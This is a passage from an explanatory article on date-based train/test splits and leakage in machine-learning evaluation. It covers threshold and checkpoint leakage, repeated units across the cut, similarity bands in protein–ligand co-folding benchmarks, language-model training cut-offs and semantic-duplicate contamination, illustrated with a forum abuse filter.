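*Beyond IID* (2026) gives an example of two people using the same payment records. Alice looks for fraud among past payments, so a random test set suits her, and a date split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop fraud in new payments, so he needs a date split. The forum needs one too.

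### Refitting on all the earlier data

The engineers can get the benefits of late validation without leaving the newest messages out of the final model. They first train on January to September and use October to December to choose the settings. Then they retrain from scratch with those settings on the whole of 2024 and test the new model. This retraining, called refitting, removes the three-month lag and gives the model a third more data.

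The refitted model has no validation data left. If the best checkpoint came after six passes through nine months of messages, the engineers have to guess the equivalent for twelve months. Six passes would now update the model's parameters a third more times, while keeping the number of updates the same would mean four and a half passes. The engineers also can't use the October to December messages to reset the threshold for hiding a message, because the model has now trained on them and its scores there will be unrealistically good. The old threshold may not suit the new model. If the moderators mislabelled a batch of messages in December, the engineers may not find out until the test.

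Refitting also doesn't correct a poor choice of model. Rubachev and colleagues studied tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and read the training records as context when making predictions. Users commonly add the validation records to that context, which is much like refitting. This improved performance on shifted data, but performance on some tasks still declined as the training set grew.

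After the test, the forum may want to refit the filter once more, on the 2024 and 2025 data together, before switching it on. That is sensible, but the test score then describes an earlier model made by the same procedure, and the forum has not directly tested the model it launches.

### How the test period leaks through decisions

Suppose the engineers are unsure whether refitting helped, so they run both models on the 2025 messages and report the one that scores higher. Its score is likely to be too high, even though neither model trained on messages from 2025, because the engineers used the 2025 labels to choose it. The same thing happens if they use the test period to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a way of cleaning the data.

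Research on detecting computer intrusions has had particular trouble with this. The systems involved record which programs open which files and network connections, then flag unusual activity as a possible attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) re-tested several of them under stricter rules. Its main data comes from an April 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which attackers broke into monitored computers.

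Guerra and colleagues chose checkpoints by how well they ranked the attacks in the validation data. They set the alarm threshold at the highest score of any harmless process (a running program) in that data. Attacks were scarce, so they couldn't always put the training days before the validation days, but they insisted that no decision use the test days. For one dataset, Theia, the only usable attack before the test period fell on 10 April, so they validated on that day, trained on 11 April and tested on 12 and 13 April.

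This also affected data cleaning. A process that takes part in an attack on 13 April may have been running harmlessly on 11 April. Guerra and colleagues left such processes in the training data. Only someone with the test labels would know to delete them, and deleting them would make them unfamiliar to the detector and so easier to flag in the test. The researchers also switched off a step in one system, Orthrus, that grouped the test scores to decide which were abnormal. That step doesn't use labels, but it needs scores from the whole test period, which nobody has while an attack is under way.

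Guerra and colleagues' results for Theia show how much a threshold can matter. Their detector, Theseus, had an F1 of 0.251 at the threshold from the validation data. A simple list that flagged any program whose name or location was new did slightly better, at 0.273. When they tried other thresholds on the test data, lowering the original one by 40% raised Theseus's F1 to 0.623. They present this as a sensitivity check and keep 0.251 as the main result. If they had reported 0.623 instead, Theseus would have appeared to beat the list easily, but at a threshold they could not have chosen without the test data.

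It's easy to see why people are tempted, since thresholds from validation data can be poor. If $N$ harmless validation items and one harmless test item all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The test item therefore sets off a false alarm with probability

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

so the size of the validation set determines the rate of false alarms. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, demonstrated this on one detector. By using only part of its validation day to set the threshold, they raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464 without changing the model. The remedy is more validation data, or a different rule fixed before the test.

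Moon and colleagues also measured the effect of using test data to choose checkpoints. They inspected the code of nine published intrusion detectors and found that four used test labels to select a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. They then trained 160 models, forty for each combination of two detectors and two computers, and saved seven checkpoints of each. Their measure, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the detector ranks at least one sign of each attack near the top. Taking the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, and the largest drop was from 0.755 to 0.423.

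To check whether training should have stopped before the last checkpoint, Moon and colleagues picked each model's checkpoint using the test scores of the other 39 models. This recovered little of the difference, so most of it came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to suit each model on that test. The better detector on each computer stayed the same, so a leak of this kind can badly inflate scores without changing the ranking.

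These large effects aren't typical. Moon and colleagues found a median drop of 0.032 across a wider set of 30 combinations. For detecting abnormal graphs, *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports a gain of 3.64 points from selecting and testing on the same graphs. Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.040 AUC from choosing a model by its test score.

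The forum's engineers can avoid the problem by writing down every choice before they run the test, including whether to refit and where to set the threshold. Afterwards, they can still use the filter's mistakes on the 2025 messages to improve it, but they will then need messages from 2026 to test the improved version.

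## Finding the same sources and near-copies on both sides of the cut

Many of the people who posted in the forum in 2025 also posted in 2024, and some of them repeated what they had written before. The engineers therefore need to find out how much of the test closely resembles posts the model was trained on.

A date split assigns records by date, so records from the same unit can end up on both sides. This happens whenever the cut date falls between the unit's first and last records. The longer units last, the more of them a cut divides. A hard drive can report for years, so almost any cut date falls partway through its life, while few visits to an online shop span a cut date.

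Shared units help a model when their labels stay mostly the same over time. Suppose one member types in capitals and ends every message with the same three emojis, and the moderators marked nearly all of this member's 2024 messages as harmful. Even without the account name, the filter can learn that this style means "harmful". It will then classify most of the member's 2025 messages correctly without having learned anything about insults or threats.

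### Measuring how recognisable a unit is

Hendel devised a way to measure this before training any model for the real task, and applied it to seven public datasets, including records of hard drives, mortgages, ships, students' clicks and intensive-care patients.

The identity test starts with one record, say a drive's readings on 1 March. It pairs this record with the same drive's readings from 1 May, and separately with another drive's readings from 1 May. A classifier then has to tell which pair comes from a single drive. The drives used to train the classifier are not among those used to test it, so it can't simply memorise them. Both pairs share the first record and the time between records, so only the identity of the second drive differs. If the readings carried no trace of the individual drive, the two kinds of pair would have the same distribution:

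$$(X_{i,t},\, X_{i,t+\delta}) \overset{d}{=} (X_{i,t},\, X_{j,t+\delta})$$

Here $X_{i,t}$ is the record of unit $i$ at time $t$, $\delta$ is the delay, and $j$ is a different unit. The expected AUC would then be 0.5.

Drives and mortgages both scored 1.000, ships 0.955 and students' clicks 0.660. A high score could just mean that the two units are of different types, such as a tug and a tanker, so Hendel repeated the test with the second unit drawn from the five most similar candidates. Drives still scored 0.993 and mortgages 0.998, but clicks fell to 0.542, which suggests that clicks differ mostly by kind of student rather than by individual.

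Preprocessing can make units easier to recognise. Hospitals don't measure everything every hour, so gaps are commonly filled by carrying the last measurement forward. In the intensive-care data, this raised the identity AUC from 0.916 to 0.993, because the repeated values link a patient's records. Having the same patients in training and test also exaggerated the benefit of carrying values forward when predicting sepsis within 12 hours. The method seemed to improve AUC by 0.163 with shared patients, but by 0.046 when the test patients were new.

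### What shared units add to the score

Hendel then measured how much the score on a prediction task rises when the same units appear in both training and test data. In each comparison, Hendel tested two models on the same records. The first was trained only on records from units outside the test set. For the second, Hendel replaced some of those training records with records from the test units, keeping the number of positives and negatives the same. The difference in AUC is the effect of having the test units in training.

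Hendel's date split put 80% of the time points before the cut. About 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records on both sides. A third version left a gap by training the models on records up to the 70th percentile of time and testing them on records after the 90th.

| Data | Effect with no date split | Effect with a date split | Effect with a date split and a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | +0.045 | +0.041 (0.022 to 0.062) | +0.019 (−0.006 to 0.044) |
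| Mortgages | +0.061 | +0.043 (0.022 to 0.064) | +0.032 (0.003 to 0.065) |
| Ships | +0.019 | +0.014 (−0.010 to 0.038) | +0.013 (−0.016 to 0.047) |

The ranges in brackets cover the middle 95% of 200 repetitions. The date split barely changed the effect for drives and removed under a third of it for mortgages. The reduction for mortgages isn't dependable, because when Hendel removed the columns that track time, such as the loan's age and remaining term, the effect was larger with a date split (0.064) than without one (0.046).

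The gap helped more, at least for drives, where it roughly halved the effect and left a range that includes zero. For mortgages, it reduced the effect by about a quarter, and the range still narrowly excludes zero. A longer gap may not remove the rest, because drives don't become harder to recognise over time. Their identity AUC was still 1.000 for records 90 to 180 days apart.

The +0.041 for drives probably overstates what shared drives add when labels are also limited to what was known at the cut. The experiment labels every record of a drive that eventually failed as positive, including records from long before the failure. A failed drive stops reporting, so a failed drive with records after the cut must have failed after it. Nobody could have labeled its earlier records positive on the day of the cut, so an engineer who followed the strict rule on dates would have left them out.

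Another of Hendel's experiments supports this reading. Hendel split each patient's hours in the sepsis task at random between training and test. Having the same patients in both raised AUC by 0.151 with values carried forward. Hendel then restricted the training hours from each test patient to earlier ones whose outcome was known by the time of the prediction. The effect disappeared (−0.007, with a range of −0.014 to 0.001), although the patients were as recognisable as before. All the hours that qualified were negative, since a patient who already had sepsis would no longer be in the test. Recognising the patient therefore gave no information about when sepsis would begin. The stricter rule also reduced how much data the test patients contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition.

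The students' clicks also showed no clear effect (+0.002, with a range of −0.003 to 0.006), presumably because there was so little to recognise. For ships, the ranges include zero once the data is split by date. So a high identity score is a reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

### When the model will meet the same units again

As with the forum's own members, the same units can legitimately appear on both sides of the cut if the model will be used on them again, provided that training uses only information available before each prediction. Hendel advises choosing the split based on the intended use, regardless of the identity test's result. A company that monitors its own drives will still have most of the same drives next month, so a test that excludes them would measure performance on a task the company rarely has.

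The forum can measure performance on familiar and unfamiliar accounts in a single test by excluding a random fifth of accounts from training. The engineers train on the other accounts' messages from 2024, then score the two groups' 2025 messages separately. Because the accounts were split at random, a clear difference between the groups' scores shows how much it helps the model to have trained on an account's earlier messages. Comparing old members with people who joined in 2025 would be easier, but newcomers may differ in other ways. For instance, more of them may be spammers.

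The engineers also have to decide what counts as a unit. In another experiment, Hendel tested on drives absent from training and varied whether training included other drives of the same model. Including them raised AUC by 0.105, more than twice the effect of including the test drives' own records in the earlier comparison. A company about to buy a new model of drive should therefore hold out whole models. By the same reasoning, an unseen account on the same forum is only a rough substitute for an account on another forum, where people may use different slang and argue about different things.

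### Overlapping records and familiar people

Records on opposite sides of the cut may contain some of the same raw data, or they may be separate recordings of the same person. Both kinds of overlap can help a model, and they are easy to confuse. Subramanian (2026) distinguished them in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, a study of models that forecast how patients walk.

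The data came from sensors that recorded the force under the feet of 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease. Each model received 1.28 seconds of the signal and predicted a 0.32-second stretch shortly afterwards. A new window began every 0.64 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training signal.

Subramanian split the windows in three ways. The first split was random. The second cut each recording into blocks separated by a gap of 3.52 seconds, so the two sides shared recordings and patients but no raw data. The third kept all of each patient's windows on one side.

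| Split | GRU | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.1227 | 0.1442 | 0.1460 |
| No overlapping windows | 0.1393 | 0.1598 | 0.1572 |
| Unseen patients | 0.1961 | 0.1763 | 0.1755 |

The columns show three types of neural network. For the GRU, which processes a signal step by step, removing the overlap accounted for less than a quarter of the total rise in error, and switching to unseen patients accounted for most of it. The GRU was the best of the three on random windows but the worst on unseen patients. Each figure comes from a single training run, but when Subramanian repeated the unseen-patient test with three runs per model, the GRU was again the worst.

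The last step in the table removes the patient and the recording together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Subramanian could separate the two for the 54 patients who had more than one recording. Including another recording of the same patient in training reduced the GRU's error on an unseen recording from 0.2177 to 0.1556. The other two networks' errors fell less, by about 0.02 each. As a check, Subramanian also ran a method that repeats the last value and learns nothing from training, and its error hardly changed across the three splits.

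Like the middle row of the table, a date split with a gap separates the raw data but leaves the same people on both sides. The comparison is inexact because Subramanian did not split anything by date and the recordings are short.

### New items that resemble old ones

Holding out units doesn't help if a new unit is nearly the same as an old one. Structural biology has a well-studied case. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together, which drug designers want to know. These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Developers usually train them on structures released up to a certain date and test them on later ones. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, calls this approach problematic because researchers often deposit structures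 that are similar or even identical to earlier ones.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure the consequences. Its 2,600 protein–ligand systems all became public after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four models they compared. For each system $q$ they searched the older structures for the closest match:

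$$\text{similarity}(q) = 100 \times \max_{s\,\in\,\text{training}} \big[\text{SuCOS}(q,s) \times \text{coverage}(q,s)\big]$$

SuCOS measures how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features, and coverage is the share of the protein's binding pocket that lines up with the older pocket. Both run from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a familiar ligand in an unfamiliar pocket gets a low score. For example, a SuCOS of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.2 give a similarity of 18 out of 100.

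The public version of the test set, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, leaves out ligands with more than a hundred close relatives in the training data. The other 2,073 systems fall into these bands:

| Similarity to training | Systems |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 |
| 20–30 | 106 |
| 30–40 | 149 |
| 40–50 | 272 |
| 50–60 | 301 |
| 60–70 | 364 |
| 70–80 | 328 |
| 80–100 | 477 |

More than half of the systems (1,169) score 60 or more, and only 76, fewer than 4%, are in the lowest band. A model that failed on all 76 would lose less than four percentage points overall.

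Škrinjar and colleagues count a prediction as a success if the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position and its contacts with the protein are mostly right. All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. Walters describes the decline as almost linear and says that, below 80% similarity, success rates were noticeably lower than the 80–90% that most co-folding studies report.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar systems were simply harder by running a physics-based docking program, which doesn't depend on similar examples. They gave it the true shape of the protein and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well in every band, so nothing about the physics of the low-similarity systems makes them especially difficult. The researchers also tried a simple method that copies the ligand's position from the closest training structure and adjusts it slightly.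 In the high-similarity bands, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when they judged success by position alone. A good score in those bands is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than where similar ligands sit.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested four models on the 90 ligands in the lowest band and on FoldBench, a more general benchmark that defines success the same way.

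| Model | FoldBench (526 cases) | Lowest band (90 ligands) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

With 90 ligands, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way, so the order of the first three models in the lowest band is uncertain. All four models' scores fall from the general benchmark by far more than this margin.

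Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, reported that its IsoDDE system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the lowest band. Clinlabint's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the rates as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. That would be a real advance on unfamiliar structures, but outsiders can't run the system. The comparison is fair only if IsoDDE trained on nothing released after September 2021, because the bands measure similarity to structures from before then.

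Which similarity band a test system falls into depends on the training data. Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. When Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated similarity for this later cut-off, more test systems fell into the high bands, but Boltz-2 did not discernibly improve on its predecessor at a given level of similarity. A later cut-off therefore shortens the test period and leaves fewer unfamiliar items to test on.

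A test made up mostly of familiar items can also hide an important difference in performance. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports results for Boltz-2 on 50 proteins from families the model already knew and 50 from families new to it, with and without an alignment (a table of related protein sequences). On the familiar families, the model succeeded 66% of the time either way. On the new families, it succeeded 46% of the time with the alignment and 2% without.

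### How far to trust a similarity band

A similarity band describes a group of items and can be badly wrong about any one of them. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined sets of 25 predictions that seven models had made for the same inputs. In 367 sets where similarity was at least 80%, no prediction was correct. Yet for one target with a similarity of 4.6%, every model got all 25 predictions right. Similarity predicted whether a model's top prediction was correct with an average AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.866 for agreement among the model's own repeated predictions.

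A single number covers only some aspects of similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the models' successes in the low-similarity bands came mainly from ligands that are common across the archive, such as cofactors, which many proteins use. These ligands counted as unfamiliar because they sat in unfamiliar pockets, but the models had trained on many examples of the molecules themselves. A common rule that treats two proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequences match also misses many pairs that hold similar ligands in the same way.

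Unfamiliar ligands are also less of a problem when the protein is well known. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ligands that bind one protein. The models put 90% to 92% of the ligands in the right part of the binding site, compared with 80% for conventional docking, and could accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in training. These percentages aren't comparable with those from Runs N' Poses, which uses a stricter standard than placing the ligand in the right part of the site.

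Checking test data for similarity to the training data also misses leaks through decisions such as model selection. Reviewers of an earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from between September 2021 and January 2023 to choose their final model. Some of those structures may be in the test set. Checks against the training data wouldn't reveal this use, because the model wasn't trained on them.

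### Checking the forum's split

The forum can run similar checks on its messages, starting with the cheapest.

The engineers first normalise each message by removing unimportant differences, such as capital letters, extra spaces and link addresses. They then compute a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical text and almost certainly different for different text. Any hash found both before and after the cut date marks a copy. Replacing every link with the same placeholder would expose the scam that spammers reposted with new links.

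*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes PrimeVul, a collection of code for testing vulnerability detectors. The researchers stripped the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and hashed what was left. They removed duplicates across the collection and discarded functions that had the same hash before and after a repair, since only the layout had changed. Normalising more heavily, for example by removing numbers, could make a faulty function and its repaired version look identical, because a repair may change only a single number, such as the size of a buffer.

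Ding and colleagues also split their dataset, PrimeVul, by date. A seven-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, and 3.09% on PrimeVul. PrimeVul also has new, more accurate labels and no exact duplicates, and either could have changed the score a great deal, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the date split. Isolating the effect of dates would require comparing a random split and a date split of the same cleaned data.

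Hashing fails as soon as one word changes, so the next step is to search for near-copies. One standard method breaks each message into overlapping three-word sequences and compares the resulting sets $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A 40-word message with no repeated phrases contains 38 three-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share 35 of 41 distinct sequences and $J$ is about 0.85. In a seven-word message, the same change leaves two of eight shared, and $J$ is 0.25. A single threshold will therefore miss near-copies among short messages, and the engineers should read some of the pairs just below it before choosing a value.

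The third step is to group the messages by account, and also by thread if arguments continue past the cut date. The engineers count how many test messages come from accounts in the training data, and report separate scores for accounts the model has and hasn't trained on. They should also look for groups within the test set. Runs N' Poses contains 171 structures of one coronavirus protein with different molecules attached, which provide less evidence than 171 independent tests would. Škrinjar and colleagues repeated their analysis with one structure from each group of similar ones and found the same trend.

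It's usually better to keep the copies on both sides of the cut. A test without repeated spam would underestimate how much the filter will catch, and deleting the older copies from the training data would mean testing a different filter from the one the forum plans to use. The engineers can instead find each test message's highest $J$ with any training message, sort the test messages into bands by that value, and report a score for each band.

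Suppose the test contains 400 harmful messages. The filter catches 152 of the 160 that are near-copies of training messages (95%) and 144 of the other 240 (60%), so its overall recall is 296 out of 400, or 74%. If next year brings less repeated spam, the forum should expect recall closer to 60%. Recall works better than AUC for this comparison because nearly all the near-copies may be spam, which would leave too few harmless messages in that group to calculate a reliable AUC.

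The engineers can borrow two further checks from the protein research. One is to give each test message the label of its closest match in the training data. If this does almost as well as the filter in the top band, the filter's score there mostly measures copying. The other is to run a method that never trained on the 2024 messages, such as a fixed list of slurs and threats. If it also does worse in the low bands, the messages there may be harder to classify as well as less similar to the training data.

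All of these checks compare wording or sources, so they can miss a semantic duplicate, a training text that gives the answer to a test item in different words. They also require access to the training data. The forum has its own messages from 2024, but it probably doesn't have the text the base model trained on.

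## Checking what the base model saw before fine-tuning

The filter may also depend on a third body of data, besides the forum's own messages and the base model's training text. Suppose the forum has so few threats that the engineers ask another company's language model to write two thousand more for the training set. That model's own training data influence what it writes.

The test has to be later than all three:

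$$\min_i t_i > \max\,(T_{\text{base}},\; T_{\text{tune}},\; T_{\text{gen}})$$

Here $t_i$ is the earliest date of test item $i$. The terms on the right are the last dates in the base model's training data, the fine-tuning data, and the training data of any model that generated examples or labels. If these are January 2026, December 2024 and April 2026, the test data can start in May 2026, and the forum's 2025 messages are too old. To use them, the engineers would need a base model and a generating model whose training data both end by December 2024.

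If another model generated the fine-tuning examples, the date its own training data ended also matters, and this is easy to overlook. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) lists Alpaca's training data only as coming from the OpenAI model that wrote its examples. That model's data ended in June 2021, and the data for Alpaca's base model, LLaMA, ended in August 2022, so the base model sets the date. A generator with more recent data than LLaMA's would set the date instead. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) derives a formal condition for avoiding leakage and shows that meeting it separately in pretraining and in instruction tuning is enough. The models' developers discard any text dated after the cut-off.

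*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) applied the rule to eight language models at once. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical studies from public data. The models' stated cut-offs ran from September 2025 to June 2026, so the benchmark used only papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. Each paper was dated by its earliest appearance anywhere, including as a draft, which ruled out 95 candidates.

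*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting events, instead filters questions separately for each model by its cut-off. This keeps more questions, but models with different cut-offs then answer different sets. A forum comparing two base models should use the later cut-off for both.

Even a correctly dated item can have a predictable answer. Li and colleagues gave one model, GPT-6 Sol, only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cut-off. It labelled 1,814 of the findings as unknown to it. Yet where those studies had found an effect, it predicted the direction and statistical significance correctly 81% of the time. This was largely because it tended to predict effects, and it was right about only 17% of the null results. The researchers therefore ran every benchmark task with and without access to data, and models passed 24% to 51% of tasks without it. For the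 forum, the equivalent is to test the base model before fine-tuning, which shows how much of the final score does not come from the 2024 messages.

### Stated and actual cut-offs

Applying the rule requires the date of the last training text, which may differ from the stated knowledge cut-off. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), developers state a cut-off to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to give test designers a guarantee.

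Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, the end of its "reliable" knowledge and the end of its training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* table lists these as January 2025 and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 2026 version of the table lists August 2025 and January 2026 for what appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data. An engineer who relied on the help page could build a test from messages written in autumn 2025 and wrongly assume that the model hadn't trained on anything that recent.

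Paleka and colleagues point out that a cut-off may not cover the user preferences a developer collects after pretraining to refine the model. They also describe an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had a stated cut-off of October 2023. By default, the model answered that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the instructions gave its cut-off as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that the model was trained on data from after its stated cut-off, but in October newspapers had already discussed a November visit, so the date could have been a guess.

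Li and Flanigan raise the possibility that a provider trains on test data sent to its models, which could expose even private data. Later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on the FOMC dataset, which was released after the models' training data supposedly ended. FOMC's creators had tested it on OpenAI's models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have trained on what they sent. The forum's engineers should therefore check a provider's terms before they run test messages through its model.

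A stated cut-off can also be too late, when a model knows little about the last months before it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

| Model | Stated cut-off | Detected breaks |
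|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cut-off. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05, perhaps because different stages of training used data from different years. Asking a model for its cut-off can't replace such a test, as GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021.

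One reason for early breaks is that recent web crawls contain a lot of old text. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each model predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019. Older copies of the articles had come in through web crawls, and the software for removing duplicates had missed many of them because the wording differed slightly. The training data for another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. Messages from a forum that blocks crawlers could also end up in training data if other sites quote them.

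These methods estimate when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, which can be long before the date of the last training text, so they can justify a later test date but never an earlier one. If the forum used GPT-OSS-120B, the test date would still have to be after July 2024, because the training data may include a few texts from that month. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the break in April 2022 is a reason to distrust the stated cutoff date.

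Some developers don't publish a training cut-off for their models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models fine-tuned from one of these, Qwen3. The researchers argue that memorised facts would help little, because the task is to compare two research ideas and they had removed the results from the descriptions. They also tested a version based on Llama 3.1, whose stated cut-off is December 2023, on entries from 2024 onwards. This test is stronger evidence than the argument, although it concerns a different base model.

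The model's release date, which RATIO used, is the safest date to split on, provided that the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead allowing a few months after the stated cut-off, but the time between cut-off and release has been shrinking, so the two dates are often close. Splitting on the release date can still fail for a hosted model if the provider adds recent facts to its system prompt. Claude's reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration when the model's cut-off was November 2024.

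Further pretraining moves the cutoff date again. For *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers continued training six models. Other articles about the same news could have revealed the answers to their earlier test questions, so they wrote new ones from web pages published after the new training data ended. Five of the six models still improved on the later questions.

### Old texts that teach the answer to a new question

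One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The published training data of the language model Olmo 3 include a semantic duplicate, which is a function that does the same job by a different method. String matching would miss the duplicate, but a model that has learned it can solve the MBPP problem.

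In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for such semantic duplicates. They covered a random 1% of the pretraining data and everything from the later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the texts closest to each test item. They then used a language model to judge whether these candidates were duplicates, checking up to a hundred per item from each of five datasets. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site.

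Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. False positives, however, raise the figures. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would give about three quarters of the problems a spurious duplicate, if the errors were independent. The CodeForces figure depends on how many of these errors remained after a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because about 40% of a sample of its close matches were duplicates.

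Developers' usual filters caught few of the duplicates. The best single method, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of those from CodeForces. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The search also found exact copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's datasets. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this.

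Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting each benchmark in half at random. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the problems in one half, then tested it on both halves. MuSR, the third benchmark, consists of reasoning problems set in short stories.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies: copied half / other half | After semantic duplicates: duplicated half / other half |
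|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |

The MuSR row shows the best result from three kinds of semantic duplicate, and the ZebraLogic row gives the range over four. On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points even on problems whose duplicates the model had not trained on. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates produced no comparable gain on any of the three benchmarks.

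A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. If 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP problem are duplicates of it, that is 4 texts in 10,000. The researchers therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR problems, four for each. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 problems was higher than with clean data by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and by 9.9 points for Qwen3. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

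The rate is realistic for any one problem, but the 125 problems together made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows that this much contamination can raise scores, but not how far contamination has raised any model's published result.

Spiesberger and colleagues also argue that the gains are shallow, meaning that they extend to the rest of the same benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence for this is weaker. They compared MuSR with TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a task may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved. They compared ZebraLogic with a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. They compared MBPP with HumanEval, another programming benchmark, and the gain did extend to it,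 with the score rising from 55.3% to 67.0%.

A date split wouldn't remove semantic duplicates of this kind, because a correctly dated programming problem from 2026 can call for a method that a website explained in 2015. But the study didn't test a date split, and its figures of 76% and 100% don't measure the share of new problems with older duplicates, because some of the duplicates it found may be solutions and variants that people wrote after the problems came out. Repeating the search with problems published after Olmo 3's training data ends would measure that share.

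For the forum, the equivalent is an old accusation in new words. As with the recycled scams, this matters only if the engineers want to know whether the filter can recognise an unfamiliar form of abuse. If so, they could choose a base model whose training data is public and search that data by meaning as well as by wording.

### Practice at the type of task

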